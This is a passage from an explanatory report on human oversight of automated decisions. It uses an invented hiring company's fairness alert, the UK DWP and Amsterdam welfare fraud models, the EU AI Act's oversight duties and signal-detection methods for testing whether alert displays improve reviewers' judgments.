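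The trial did not involve an algorithm, and a clinician has less control over a patient's blood sugar than a company has over its hiring system. Even so, the reports closely resemble a group alert sent to caseworkers, who would also learn about a pattern they have little power to correct. In a newer pilot, Gleason, Srinivas and colleagues (2026, *Confronting Disparities*) emailed ten obstetric clinicians their own patients' outcomes by race and also offered them coaching sessions, but ten clinicians are too few to show whether care improved.

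### Who does what after the hiring alert

At the invented company, the manager should own the alert because the manager can change or suspend the system. An engineer who owned it would have to ask someone else to approve most remedies. The manager doesn't have to investigate, only make sure that each step happens by an agreed date.

| Step | Who does it | Result for the 0.70 alert |
|---|---|---|
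| Confirm the data | Engineer | The counts are correct |
| Rule out chance | Engineer | The previous month has a similar gap |
| Find the cause | Engineer and an experienced caseworker | The system marks applicants down for career breaks |
| Choose a remedy | Manager | Remove the penalty and reread 18 applications |
| Check that the disparity moved | A second engineer | Group B's results improve on the same applications |

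The engineer checks for data errors first because the check is quick and an error can make the other steps pointless. Suppose 40 of group B's 200 applications had still been waiting for a recommendation when the software counted them. The correct selection rate would have been 42 / 160, or 26%, and the ratio would have been 0.875 instead of 0.70. The engineer also looks for duplicate applications and wrongly recorded groups, and in this case finds that the counts are right.

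One month's difference was barely significant (p ≈ 0.04), so the engineer checks the month before. That month, the system recommended 58 of 200 people from A and 44 of 200 from B, a ratio of 0.76. If the alert for that month had gone to an unread inbox, someone would find it now. Over the two months, the selection rates are 29.5% and 21.5%, with p ≈ 0.009. The evidence is slightly weaker than that p-value suggests, because the engineer started with a month that had already stood out, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

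To find the cause, the engineer can split the results by job, date and version of the system, then remove one scoring rule at a time and run the same applications again. Suppose the system lowers scores for career breaks longer than six months, and the company's standard for who counts as "qualified" contains the same rule. Then the equal true positive rates can't be trusted.

The engineer hides each applicant's group and gives the caseworker the applications that failed the standard only because of a career break. The caseworker finds that the system rejected 18 people who could do the job, 4 from group A and 14 from group B.

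| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified under the old standard | 80 | 50 |
| Also qualified, but marked down for a break | 4 | 14 |
| Qualified in total | 84 | 64 |
| Qualified and recommended | 48 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 57% | 47% |

The true positive rates, which had appeared equal, actually differ by about ten percentage points. The alert on the selection rate therefore warranted an investigation, although the company could not have known that from the two original measures.

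### Choosing a remedy

The quickest remedy is to correct individual cases. Caseworkers can reconsider the 18 applicants without waiting for a software change, but only while the jobs are still open. This helps people the system has already turned down, but not next month's applicants.

Removing the penalty helps future applicants. The engineer can make the change, but the manager should approve it after checking that the job doesn't require continuous employment. Lowering the cut-off score for group B alone would also clear the alert but leave the faulty rule in place. This could be illegal in the United States, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for applicants of different races, sexes, religions or national origins.

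Changing the alert threshold is appropriate when the threshold is at fault, for instance because it produces constant alerts about groups of 20 people, but not as a way to close the alert under investigation. The manager has an interest in closing that alert, so someone else should approve any change. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends this kind of second check, known as the four-eyes principle, for critical decisions. The second person can either review the first person's decision or make a separate one without seeing it. Separate decisions are less likely to share a mistake, but they take more time.

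Pausing the system makes sense when the disparity is large and the engineer can't find the cause quickly. During the pause, the company needs enough staff to read applications without the system. At the invented company, the cause is known and easy to remove, so a pause of a day or two while the engineer tests the fix would probably be enough.

Sometimes the right response is to leave the system alone. If the job required a licence that fewer people in group B held, and nobody could do the work safely without it, the company might keep the requirement. The manager should record the evidence, who reviewed it and a date to review the decision again. "Reviewed, no action" is not enough, because a later reader couldn't tell whether the manager had found a good explanation or had been too busy to look for one.

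### Checking that the repair worked

The second engineer can test the repair by running the old applications through the new version. Because the applicants are the same, any difference in the results comes from the change to the system. Suppose the new version also recommends two of the four qualified people from A who had career breaks and nine of the 14 from B, and nobody else's result changes:

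| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended from A and from B | 60 and 42 | 62 and 51 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| True positive rate in A and in B | 57% and 47% | 60% and 61% |

The repair nearly closes the gap in true positive rates. The ratio stays below 1 because a smaller share of group B is qualified, even under the company's corrected standard.

The next month's alert is a poor test of whether the repair worked. If the true selection rates are now 31% and 25.5%, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 by chance in about 43% of months, setting off the alert again. Without the repair, the ratio would have stayed above 0.8 in about 22% of months, so the alert could also disappear after a failed repair. The company would learn more by combining several months of data and checking whether qualified applicants with career breaks now get recommendations as often as other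 qualified applicants.

### When nobody responds

An alert with a named owner can still go unanswered, so the company needs a deadline after which the case passes to the owner's superior. When an operator misses an alert, the EDPS recommends investigating the whole arrangement, including the number of alerts, the thresholds and the instructions, instead of blaming the individual. A manager who fears blame also has a reason to describe a real disparity as a false alarm.

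Formal authority to act may not be enough. EDPS describes a Polish employment service whose algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment, who put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, might also fail to act on an alert unless senior managers made clear that they wanted a response.

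A company with one or two alerts a month can rehearse the procedure. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray scans and then tells staff whether they found them. EDPS suggests this practice as a model for keeping overseers attentive. The hiring company could do the same with an invented disparity in a test copy of its data. It would find out whether the right person received the alert and whether anyone checked the counts before changing the system.

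### The UK benefits model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an unusually detailed record of a disparity and how the department responded. People who apply for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. A model flags requests with a high risk of fraud, and a member of staff decides whether to approve them.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP divided each group's referral rate by that of a comparison group. It calculated the same ratio for the share of referred requests that staff then rejected, treating those requests as correct referrals. DWP considered a ratio notable if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25, and tested separately for statistical significance.

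| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of rejection rates after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

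The model referred people aged 66 and over about 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff were much less likely to reject the older group's requests. But the older group made up only 0.1% of the data, because most people that age can't claim the benefit, and DWP advises caution about the figure.

DWP judged a result good when both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1. By that test, the model was working well for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness, but less well for people over 44 and non-UK nationals. DWP decided to keep using the model, retrain it and then measure the disparities again. It described the remaining concerns about discrimination as minimal.

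The test considers the direction of each ratio but not its size, so it can miss a problem. DWP's tables give ratios without the underlying rates, but an example shows what they could mean. Suppose the model refers ten of every 1,000 requests from each comparison group, and staff reject half of those. The published ratios would then imply:

| Per 1,000 requests | Referred | Rejected by staff | Approved after a check |
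|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Aged 55–65 | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Non-UK nationals | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| Couples | 8 | 1 | 7 |

In this example, the model sends legitimate requests from couples for checking more often than those from single claimants, although DWP classed the result for couples as good. The same would be true whenever staff reject more than about a fifth of single claimants' referrals. For people aged 55 to 65, whatever rejection rate is assumed, staff must have checked and approved requests at least 2.8 times as often as for the comparison group.

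Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in rejection as referrals of UK nationals, which suggests that the model's referrals were equally accurate for both groups. But non-UK nationals with legitimate requests faced more than twice as many checks.

DWP had reasons to keep the model running. The model's referrals were about three times as likely to uncover fraud as a random sample that mixed high-risk and low-risk requests. Checking every request would burden more people. The median delay for a referred request that staff approved was one day, and a person always made the decision. Having a person decide can protect someone from a wrongful refusal, but it doesn't address the disparity DWP measured, which was in who got singled out for a check.

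### Who saw the UK figures, and what followed

DWP knew about disparities for some time before it published them. An internal analysis in February 2024 found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP had mentioned a fairness analysis in its annual report and said the results raised no immediate concerns, but did not include them, as Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* points out.

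UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that by July 2024 DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week because of some evidence of bias concerning older claimants. The 2.80 ratio for people aged 55 to 65 comes from the year ending March 2025, so the weekly analysis had not removed the disparity. DWP did not promise to publish its analysis until Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

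The staff who check requests don't know that a referral came from the model or see its risk score. DWP also mixes in some low-risk requests. These are sensible protections against automation bias, and they make the rejection figures more trustworthy than if staff could simply follow the score. But they also prevent these staff from noticing that the model refers too many older people, so someone who sees the totals has to do that.

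DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, names the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the owner. It commits DWP to retraining the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities. Many organisations lack an owner and a required response. However, the record gives no deadline and no target for how far the disparities should fall.

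DWP does not appear to have published a second fairness assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the disparities have changed. In July 2026 it wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The following month, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the IMA classified information and that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the direct use of nationality, but the 2.27 ratio could still come from other characteristics that differ between UK and non-UK nationals.

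The assessment also leaves out most protected groups, because age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure. DWP uses its voluntary equality questionnaire only if at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. A commitment to act on disparities therefore has little value for the other protected groups. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

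### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made a different decision about a similar model, Smart Check, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city's tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the disparity in tests. But the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often when the city tried it on real applications in 2023. After seeing these results, city officials ended the project instead of adjusting the model again, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

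Amsterdam could stop more easily than DWP because Smart Check was still a pilot and caseworkers were already doing the job without it. Amsterdam's experience is also a reason to check every group after a repair, including those that had no alert before. At the hiring company, removing the penalty for career breaks might help group B but also change the results for older or younger applicants.

### What the EU AI Act requires

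Some of this procedure will become a legal duty for companies in the European Union. The AI Act classifies systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

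The Act divides oversight among three parties, as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain in *Better Together?*, a legal article with the same title as the child protection study mentioned earlier. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the provider can build in the necessary controls or specify controls for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to set up. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, disregard them and stop the system.

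The hiring company would be the deployer, and its software supplier would be the provider. The caseworkers, engineer and manager could all be overseers. A caseworker who receives the 0.70 alert but has no power to reconsider an application, and no one to report the alert to, would be a doubtful choice of overseer under Article 26.

These duties extend to fairness, although the Act's binding text doesn't define it. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Corrêa and colleagues argue that these rights include the right not to suffer discrimination. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) likewise conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that oversight must cover more than accuracy. But the Act doesn't specify how much unequal treatment is too much, so it requires no particular fairness measure or alert threshold.

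Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 0.75. An overseer could reasonably decide that this isn't unfair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer has to consider European discrimination law and isn't bound by the provider's number.

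The Act leaves gaps that organisations would have to fill themselves. Corrêa and colleagues note that providers choose many of the oversight controls without knowing where customers will use the system, and that the Act doesn't require providers and customers to cooperate on those controls. The provider of the hiring software may not know that career breaks are more common among the company's applicants from group B, and the company may not know that the software penalises career breaks. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, which can reveal such problems, but Corrêa and colleagues recommend that the two sides talk before first use.

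The Act also doesn't guarantee overseers enough time. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that deployers write down what should trigger a review and how long the review should take. They also warn that individual overseers may bear too much of the burden unless the organisation has stronger duties. Naming an owner could make this worse if the company blames that person for a disparity without giving them the staff or authority to correct it.

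Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. They argue that the law should be read to require measures that reduce the bias, and that deployers share this responsibility because they control workloads and training. A strong warning could also make overseers reject good recommendations. It would be hard to prove in court that automation bias had affected a particular decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine records of how people worked. A log showing that a manager closed 30 alerts in ten minutes would be useful evidence.

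European standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical requirements. The standards bodies have been drafting documents on managing bias and on human oversight, but had not published any harmonised standards on oversight when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Until final versions are available, a company can't show compliance by following them, and even if a supplier says its dashboard meets a draft, it may not meet the final text.

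### Legal force in the United States

Workers in the United States can still sue over a practice that has unequal results, even though the legal standing of the 0.8 limit has weakened. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

In such a case, the invented company's notes from its investigation would support its defence if it had found that the licence requirement was necessary, but they could help a rejected applicant if it had kept the career-break penalty after finding that it had nothing to do with the job. A company that kept no notes to avoid that risk would have no evidence that it had investigated the alert, and the next manager would have to start again.

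## Testing whether the display improves decisions

The invented company's records may show that a manager opened, read and signed off every alert, but not whether applicants got fairer decisions as a result. A click on "acknowledge" can mean that someone understood the alert, or only that they wanted to close it. Usage logs like those from the FairAware study can show how long someone spent on a dashboard, but not whether they made better decisions afterwards. Questionnaires can't show this either. In the diabetes trial, the programme made clinicians more aware of racial disparities without improving their patients' results.

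Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For a fairness alert in hiring, that means measuring four outcomes:

- the share of unfair outputs that reviewers correct
- the share of fair outputs that they wrongly change
- the time between an alert and a correction
- the disparity between groups afterwards

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. These wrong changes are easy to forget, because a company that installs an alert is worried about missed unfairness.

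*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, suggests measuring the time to resolution. An average can mislead if it includes only closed alerts. If staff close six alerts after ten days each and leave four open for three months, the average for closed alerts is ten days. The share resolved within 30 days, 60%, is more informative because it also counts the open alerts.

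The disparity afterwards means little without the first two figures. Caseworkers could close the gap by approving people from group B at random.

### Better judgment or more intervention

If caseworkers correct more unfair outputs with a new display, they may have become better at recognising unfairness, or they may just be changing more outputs of every kind. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. They add that anyone who applies it to unfairness must first choose a standard for what counts as unfair.

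| | Reviewer changes the output | Reviewer leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair output | Correction | Miss |
| Fair output | Wrong change | Correct acceptance |

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of unfairness. Unfair outputs give a stronger impression on average, but a fair rejection can look suspicious and an unfair one can look routine. The reviewer changes an output if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from unfair and fair outputs. The response criterion, c, is how strong an impression the reviewer requires:

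d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of unfair outputs that reviewers change, and F is the share of fair outputs they change. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who changes fair and unfair outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before changing an output.

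Suppose the invented company has 200 old recommendations, 40 of them unfair and 160 fair. Three similar groups of caseworkers review them, each with a different screen:

| | No alert | Display one | Display two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair outputs changed | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Fair outputs changed | 24 of 160 (15%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.29 |
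| c | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 66% | 80% |

The values of d′ come from these calculations:

No alert: z(0.30) − z(0.15) = −0.524 + 1.036 = 0.51

Display one: z(0.50) − z(0.30) = 0 + 0.524 = 0.52

Display two: z(0.60) − z(0.15) = 0.253 + 1.036 = 1.29

With display one, corrections rose from 12 to 20, but wrong changes doubled and d′ barely moved. Caseworkers intervened more without getting better at choosing when, so counting only corrections would make the display look more successful than it was. The gendered highlights in the study of professors and teachers also increased overrides without significantly changing accuracy. With display two, caseworkers corrected twice as many unfair outputs as with no alert, without making more wrong changes.

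The percentage of correct decisions is a poor substitute for d′. A caseworker who never changed anything would be right about all 160 fair outputs and score 80%, the same as the group with display two, while correcting none of the unfair ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d′ of 2. The lower scorer remembers just as well but says "yes" too readily.

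The encyclopedia also warns against testing people on only one kind of case. In the marking experiment by Goulas and colleagues, every suggested mark was wrong, so the results show how much of the error teachers left in place but not how often they would have changed a correct mark.

These formulas assume that people's impressions of fair and unfair outputs follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, d′ can change slightly when only the criterion has moved. A small difference in d′ between two displays is therefore weak evidence that one helps people tell fair from unfair outputs better, if people's criteria differ greatly between the displays.

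### When more intervention is worth it

Compared with no alert, display one produces eight more corrections and 24 more wrong changes. The company would still benefit from it if missing an unfair output did more than three times as much harm as wrongly changing a fair one. But it could perhaps get a similar result just by telling caseworkers to intervene more readily.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion. In simplified form, a reviewer should change an output only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an unfair output as from a fair one:

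β = (number of fair outputs / number of unfair outputs) × (harm from a wrong change / harm from a miss)

If 160 outputs are fair and 40 are unfair, and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, β is 4. If a miss is four times as harmful, β falls to 1. If only 2% of outputs are unfair and the two errors are equally harmful, β rises to 49, so reviewers should intervene only when the evidence is very strong.

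A display that does well in a test can therefore do badly at work. If caseworkers using display two had the same rates of correct and wrong changes as in the test, but 20 of every 1,000 outputs were unfair, they would correct 12 of those 20 and wrongly change 147 of the 980 fair ones.

### Similar accuracy, different criteria

Benk and Miller found that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people need. They used d′ and c to compare interfaces that give recommendations with hypothesis-driven ones, which help people explore the evidence without recommending an answer. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. They practised on ten puzzles with feedback and then did ten without it. The AI was right 70% of the time.

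Benk and Miller randomly assigned participants to no AI or one of four interfaces:

| Interface | Difference in c from no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who explored without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given the plain recommendation.

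The evidence is strongest for recommendations with explanations. The difference in c between the plain recommendation and exploration alone was 0.10, with standard errors of about 0.06, so chance could explain it.

The puzzles did not involve fairness, and the direction of the effect might be different in hiring. A lower criterion in this study meant accepting a theme on weaker evidence, but a recommendation to reject an applicant could make a caseworker require more evidence before overriding it. The experiment is more useful as a model for testing displays, because comparing accuracy alone would have missed the shift in the criterion. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* also uses signal detection theory to compare designs, in two online experiments where people check information that an AI has extracted.

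### Who decides which outputs are unfair

The main objection to this method is that people disagree about which outputs are unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a software provider, the company using the system and a court may each apply a different standard. If the company chooses a standard that others reject, a high d′ shows only that its caseworkers' judgments match that standard.

One way to test the display is to plant cases whose correct result nobody disputes. For example, an engineer could take applications from clearly qualified people and change the system's recommendations to rejections. Reviewers would see these mixed in with ordinary, correct recommendations.

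In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) also taught participants a standard first, in this case a rule for deciding which employees deserved a pay rise based on three performance scores. Participants then saw employees' names, photographs and scores, along with a panel's decisions, and flagged any decision that might be biased. A decision counted as suspicious if it denied a deserved rise or granted an undeserved one.

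Across the studies, participants flagged decisions more readily if they fitted common expectations about gender discrimination, such as a woman missing out on a rise, because their criterion changed. Harm to the employee also had a large effect on the criterion and a small one on sensitivity. If all of the company's planted cases were rejected women, its caseworkers might seem readier to intervene than they would be with other cases. The planted cases should include men and women from both groups, and undeserved recommendations as well as undeserved rejections.

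Planted cases may be more obvious than real ones. The company could add real cases that the system is known to have gotten wrong, such as the 18 applicants it marked down for career breaks.

Matched pairs avoid some of the disagreement about who is qualified. If two applications are identical except for the applicant's group, the system should treat them the same. People often lack such comparisons in everyday life. Jakob and colleagues give the example of seeing a civil servant be unfriendly to an immigrant without knowing how that civil servant treats everyone else.

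If the system recommends one member of a pair and rejects the other, at least one result is wrong, but the pair doesn't show which. Pairs that differ only in group also can't reveal a rule that is unfair even when the system applies it to everyone. To test the career-break penalty, the company would have to decide that breaks are irrelevant to the job and create pairs that differ only in whether they include a break.

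For real applications, a panel of experienced assessors can judge each applicant without seeing the person's group or the system's recommendation. The panel's mistakes can hide a real improvement. If the panel mislabeled 10% of fair outputs and 10% of unfair ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the caseworkers', the measured d′ for display two would fall from 1.29 to 0.89, and its advantage over no alert from 0.78 to 0.53. If the panel and the caseworkers share a prejudice, the measured d′ can instead be too high, because they make the same mistakes.

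The company can also analyse the results under more than one definition of "qualified". If display two does best under both the old definition and the corrected one, the company can choose it without settling which definition is right.

### A trial with caseworkers

The company should randomly assign its caseworkers to different screens, or assign whole teams if colleagues discuss their cases. Participants should be the people who will use the display, working under their normal deadlines. Everyone should make the same number of decisions, because unequal numbers can make decisions appear to improve, as in the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues.

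The 200 decisions per screen in the worked example are too few to estimate either display's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for display two's advantage in d′ over no alert runs from about 0.1 to 1.4. For display one, it runs from −0.6 to 0.7, so that display could help or harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.3 in d′, the company would need about 2,000 decisions per screen, 400 of them about unfair outputs. That would take 50 caseworkers per screen making 40 decisions each, and somewhat more caseworkers in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Few companies have that many caseworkers, but a software supplier could run the trial with several customers.

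Each caseworker would see only eight unfair outputs, and some would correct all eight. H would then be 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of changes and 1 to the number of outputs. With this correction, 8 / 8 becomes 8.5 / 9, or 0.94.

Pooling everyone's decisions avoids infinite values but can make people look less sensitive than they are. For example, two reviewers who each have a d′ of 1, but criteria of −1 and 1, have a pooled d′ of 0.62. A statistical model that allows for differences between people, like those Benk and Miller used, is better.

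If 2% of outputs are unfair, a trial would need 20,000 decisions per display to include 400 unfair outputs. The company could instead run the trial in two stages. It would first compare the displays on a set of outputs in which one in five is unfair. It would then use the best display in ordinary work, with an occasional planted application, to see how caseworkers behave when unfairness is rare. Planted applications must not take an interview from a real applicant, so the software should withdraw them as soon as the caseworker has decided.

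The second stage should last at least several months, and preferably more than a year. In the medical studies of alert fatigue, one group of doctors became less responsive over 36 weeks, while overrides in Seoul began to rise only after 12 months. Comparing early and late results would show how caseworkers' behaviour had changed. If they change fewer outputs, whether fair or unfair, c has risen, and if they change as many but choose them less well, d′ has fallen.

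The trial could end with some decisions made without the system, because people can take on an AI's bias themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce this effect, a benefit the main trial might miss.

### A trial of group alerts

Signal detection theory can also describe how a whole organisation responds to group alerts. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, applied it to the US child welfare system rather than individual judges. For the invented company, H would be the share of faulty jobs that staff repair, and F the share of sound jobs that they change needlessly. Few real faults will occur in a year, so the company would also need to add artificial disparities to a test copy of its data.

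To measure the effect on real disparities, it needs a comparison group. Suppose it monitors 50 jobs each month, as in the alert budget example, where only 18% of alerts concerned a real disparity. A sound job has an 85% chance of staying within the limit the following month, and an unfair one has a 22% chance. If nobody did anything, the share of alerts that disappeared would be:

(0.82 × 0.85) + (0.18 × 0.22) = 0.74

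A manager who saw three quarters of the alerts disappear might conclude that staff were fixing the problems. To test that conclusion, the company could calculate alerts for every job but at first show them for only a random half of the jobs.

Withholding alerts about real disparities for long would be hard to justify. It is better to switch alerts on for a few jobs at a time, in random order, until all 50 have them. Staff should see any very large disparity immediately, even if the alerts for that job are not yet on.

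### What to log after launch

For each alert, the company should record:

- the measure, limit and group sizes at the time
- who received it and when they opened it
- what they decided, and why
- what changed in the system or in individual decisions, and when
- the results for each group after the change

The log should record referrals separately. A caseworker who suspects a problem but lacks the authority to fix it should refer the case to someone who can, and if the only entries were "changed" and "unchanged", the referral would look like a miss.

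The log can't reveal unfair outputs that nobody noticed, so the random rechecks of dismissed alerts should also cover some decisions that had no warning.

The company should decide which results will lead to changes before it sees them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible option. The rules could be:

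| Result compared with no alert | Response |
|---|---|
| More corrections, no more wrong changes | Keep the display |
| More corrections and more wrong changes, same d′ | Redesign it so that reviewers get evidence they can check |
| No change in decisions | Check that operators have the time and authority to act, then redesign or remove it |
| More wrong changes, no more corrections | Remove it |
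| Early improvement that fades | Reduce repeats and false alarms, then test again |
| Smaller disparity, but no more qualified people recommended | Review the remedy before keeping the display |

Evaluators should conclude that the display did not change decisions only if the trial was large enough to rule out a useful improvement. An inconclusive result from a small trial is a reason to collect more data.

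Full trials are expensive, and their results may not apply elsewhere. The paper on compliance testing contrasts them with checklists, which can confirm that staff have training and a stop button but not that they catch problems. It suggests combining the two by running an empirical test when a checklist leaves doubts. It also notes that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a staff change. The company could keep a small set of planted cases, run it after each major update, and hold a larger trial if the results get noticeably worse.

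If the company removes a warning display that doesn't help caseworkers, the software should keep measuring the disparity so that the engineer can still look for faults in the system.
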